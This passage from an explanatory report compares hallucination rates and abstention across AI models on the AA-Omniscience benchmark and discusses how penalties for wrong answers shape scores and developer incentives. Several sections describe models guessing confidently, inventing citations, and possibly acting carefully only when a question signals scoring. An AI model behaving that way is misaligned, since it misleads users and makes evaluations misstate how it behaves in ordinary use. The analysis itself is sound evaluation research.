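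GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is the share of false answers among the questions it failed to answer correctly, not among all its answers. Between 12% and 21% of all its responses were wrong. When Argon didn't give a right answer, it nearly always declined to answer. About 96% of the answers it did give were right, compared with about 79% for Opus 5.5.

Which model scores highest depends on the penalty for errors. Fable 5.2 leads when each error deducts one point. If the models gave the same answers but each error deducted 3 points, Fable 5.2 and the two Gemini models would be almost level, at 42 to 44. At 9 points per error, Argon would lead with about 29, and Fable 5.2 would fall to about −29.

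AA-Omniscience also makes up 15% of the company's main ranking, the Intelligence Index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for "non-hallucination" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). This partly follows Kalai and colleagues' recommendation to change the most widely watched scores instead of adding separate tests for hallucination. A model that abstains more can now recover some of the points it loses on accuracy.

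However, rewarding a low hallucination rate can penalize a model for knowing more. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2 learned the answers to five on which it now abstains. It would have 84 right answers and still 12 wrong ones, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 75%, because the 12 errors would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. If the index simply adds accuracy and 100% minus the hallucination rate, with the weights above, the model would gain half a point for accuracy and lose almost a full point for hallucination, so its index score would fall. Its net score would rise from 67 to 72.

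### What the gaps suggest about developers' choices

The difference between Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra is too large to be due to chance on a few questions, and it suggests that Google decided to make its models decline to answer more often. Google also seems to have accepted some loss of accuracy, since it released Argon despite a lower score on the older question set. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon answered 50% of those questions correctly, 5 percentage points less than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

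On those older questions, GPT-6 Astra was right 63% of the time and had a hallucination rate of 51%, while Argon's hallucination rate was 15%. Their overall scores on the test were 43 and 42, respectively. Astra answered more questions and Argon abstained more, but because the test penalized errors, they scored about the same despite a 13-point difference in accuracy.

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose slightly. A developer can evidently cut guessing a great deal in one generation without losing accuracy, at least when the new model also knows more. On the revised test, the rate was 50% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The higher rate needn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gave more false answers. If it got more questions right, the remaining questions were fewer and harder,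 and a higher rate on those can produce the same number of errors.

These changes count against any strong version of the incentive explanation, in which competition over accuracy keeps developers from releasing cautious models, but they fit a weaker version well. Argon tied with GPT-6 Astra for first place among the models compared at its launch, on an index that gave it credit for guessing less. Nobody outside Google knows whether the company trained Argon to earn that credit or would have made the same choice without it.

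The rates don't show why the models differ. Google may have used a reward that penalizes errors more heavily, or its models may be better at distinguishing questions they can answer from ones they can't, or both. The five models also fail on different questions, so their rates aren't based on the same material. Besides training, the amount of reasoning before an answer apparently affects how readily Gemini 4 Carbon guesses, since its rate was 11% at high reasoning effort and 4% at medium effort.

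The rate also depends on the question set. Argon's was 15% on the old set and 4% on the revised one, although GPT-6 Astra's barely changed. One possible reason is that some of the stored answers in the old set were wrong. A model that rarely guesses makes few real errors, so having a few correct answers marked wrong would raise its rate far more than it would for a model that guesses often. Whatever the cause, rates from before October 2026 can't be safely compared with later ones.

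AA-Omniscience tests single facts. A model that declines to answer half of its questions might still invent citations when a user demands five papers. Nobody has published a comparison of these models on both tasks.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Binary grading breaks this ranking by giving no answer and a wrong answer the same score. But Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI when they developed the theory, call the ranking vague, and it is compatible with almost any behavior. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, no answer could score 0.01 or 0.99. To get the best expected score, a model should answer whenever it has more than a 1% chance of being right in the first case, but only when that chance is above 99% in the second.

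Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in 2026, reports a net score that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, as AA-Omniscience does. As a policy, this would mean answering only when confidence is above 50%. Kalai and his co-authors consider that threshold better than the usual one of zero but not right for every use.

Developers' own hallucination figures are hard to compare with outside ones. Fortune (2026) followed the changes to OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra in September. An early version listed hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Within three hours, the rates had changed to 2% and 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its "best estimate of available model performance", and later changed the metric again.

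Artificial Analysis put the same model's rate at 51% that month. The two companies' figures could both be correct. If a model answered 96% of an easier set of questions correctly, got 2% wrong and abstained on 2%, it would give false answers 2% of the time, but its hallucination rate by the AA-Omniscience formula would be 50%. Both companies found that GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessor, which is more informative than either percentage alone.

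A developer can state in writing that it prefers abstaining to answering wrongly and still have a model that guesses on most of the hard questions it fails to answer correctly. To check whether the developer follows its own ranking, an outsider would need to know how much better it considers no answer than a wrong one.

### Objections to charging for errors

People who use chatbots almost never say how sure the model should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues concede that this makes ordinary tests, which don't mention scoring, more realistic than open rubrics. They reply that stating the rule makes the test fair, because it is unfair to mark a model down for guessing when the prompt doesn't give the penalty for an error. A stated rule also lets an evaluator vary the penalty and see whether the model adjusts. The ability to adjust is useful even if users never state a number, since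 a company that builds a legal research tool could state one in its instructions to the model. The negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 suggest that current models would follow such an instruction poorly.

The right penalty also depends on the subject and sometimes on the direction of the error. In the earlier elevator example, overstating the capacity limit is more dangerous than understating it. Artificial Analysis makes a similar point about programming, where trying something that might not work is often useful. Yet AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer whether it is a drug dose or a publication year. An evaluator can at least report results at several penalties, which would have shown that Fable 5.2 and Argon suit different uses. A harder test would leave the penalty out and score the model on whether it judges the stakes correctly itself. Kalai and his co-authors see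 value in that, but someone would have to put a number on each harm.

A more serious worry is that a model might learn to be careful only when a question mentions scoring. If developers trained on open rubrics, the model might treat the note about penalties as a cue and keep guessing when a lawyer simply asks for a case. Kalai and his co-authors argue that today's models already behave as if they were always taking an exam, and that a stated rule would let them tell an exam from ordinary use. But that works only if a model is cautious when no rule is stated, and models vary widely in this. On the plain SimpleQA questions, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained about a third of the time and Gemini 3 Pro about 1% of the time.

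The remedy is to keep some tests that penalize wrong answers without mentioning the penalty in the question. The two-answer check raised all four models' scores under those conditions, so hidden penalties also reward caution. They measure a model's default behavior, which is what users will get. A model that does well on them could still fail to adjust to an open rubric, and vice versa.

The commercial objection is that people may abandon a chatbot that keeps saying "I don't know". Argon declined to answer about half of the AA-Omniscience questions. That rate would be intolerable in everyday use, but the test's questions are difficult and most requests are easier. The Gemini results also don't show how the public would react, because only selected users had access to either model when Artificial Analysis tested it.

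When a model abstains, the system can search the web or pass the question to another model. *Honesty over Accuracy* tested the second option with its series of models trained on different penalties, starting with the most cautious and moving to a less cautious one after each abstention. On hard mathematics problems, this gave 90.0% right answers with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem, compared with 88.5% for the model trained without a penalty. On logic puzzles, asking the same cautious model again raised the share it solved from 77.5% to 92.5%.

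This is less promising for citations and birthdays. Another attempt may solve a puzzle, but if no model has learned a date, trying again can only produce another guess, and the last model in that series almost never abstains. The system needs a source where it can look up the missing fact.

A model could also offer a guess and label it as one. Neither SimpleQA's three grades nor the AA-Omniscience net score gives extra credit for "probably 2019, but check", although many users would prefer that to no answer. Kalai and his co-authors acknowledge that their scheme leaves such answers out. A test could score them with the reward that Damani and colleagues used in training, which penalizes a wrong answer less when the model gives it with low confidence.
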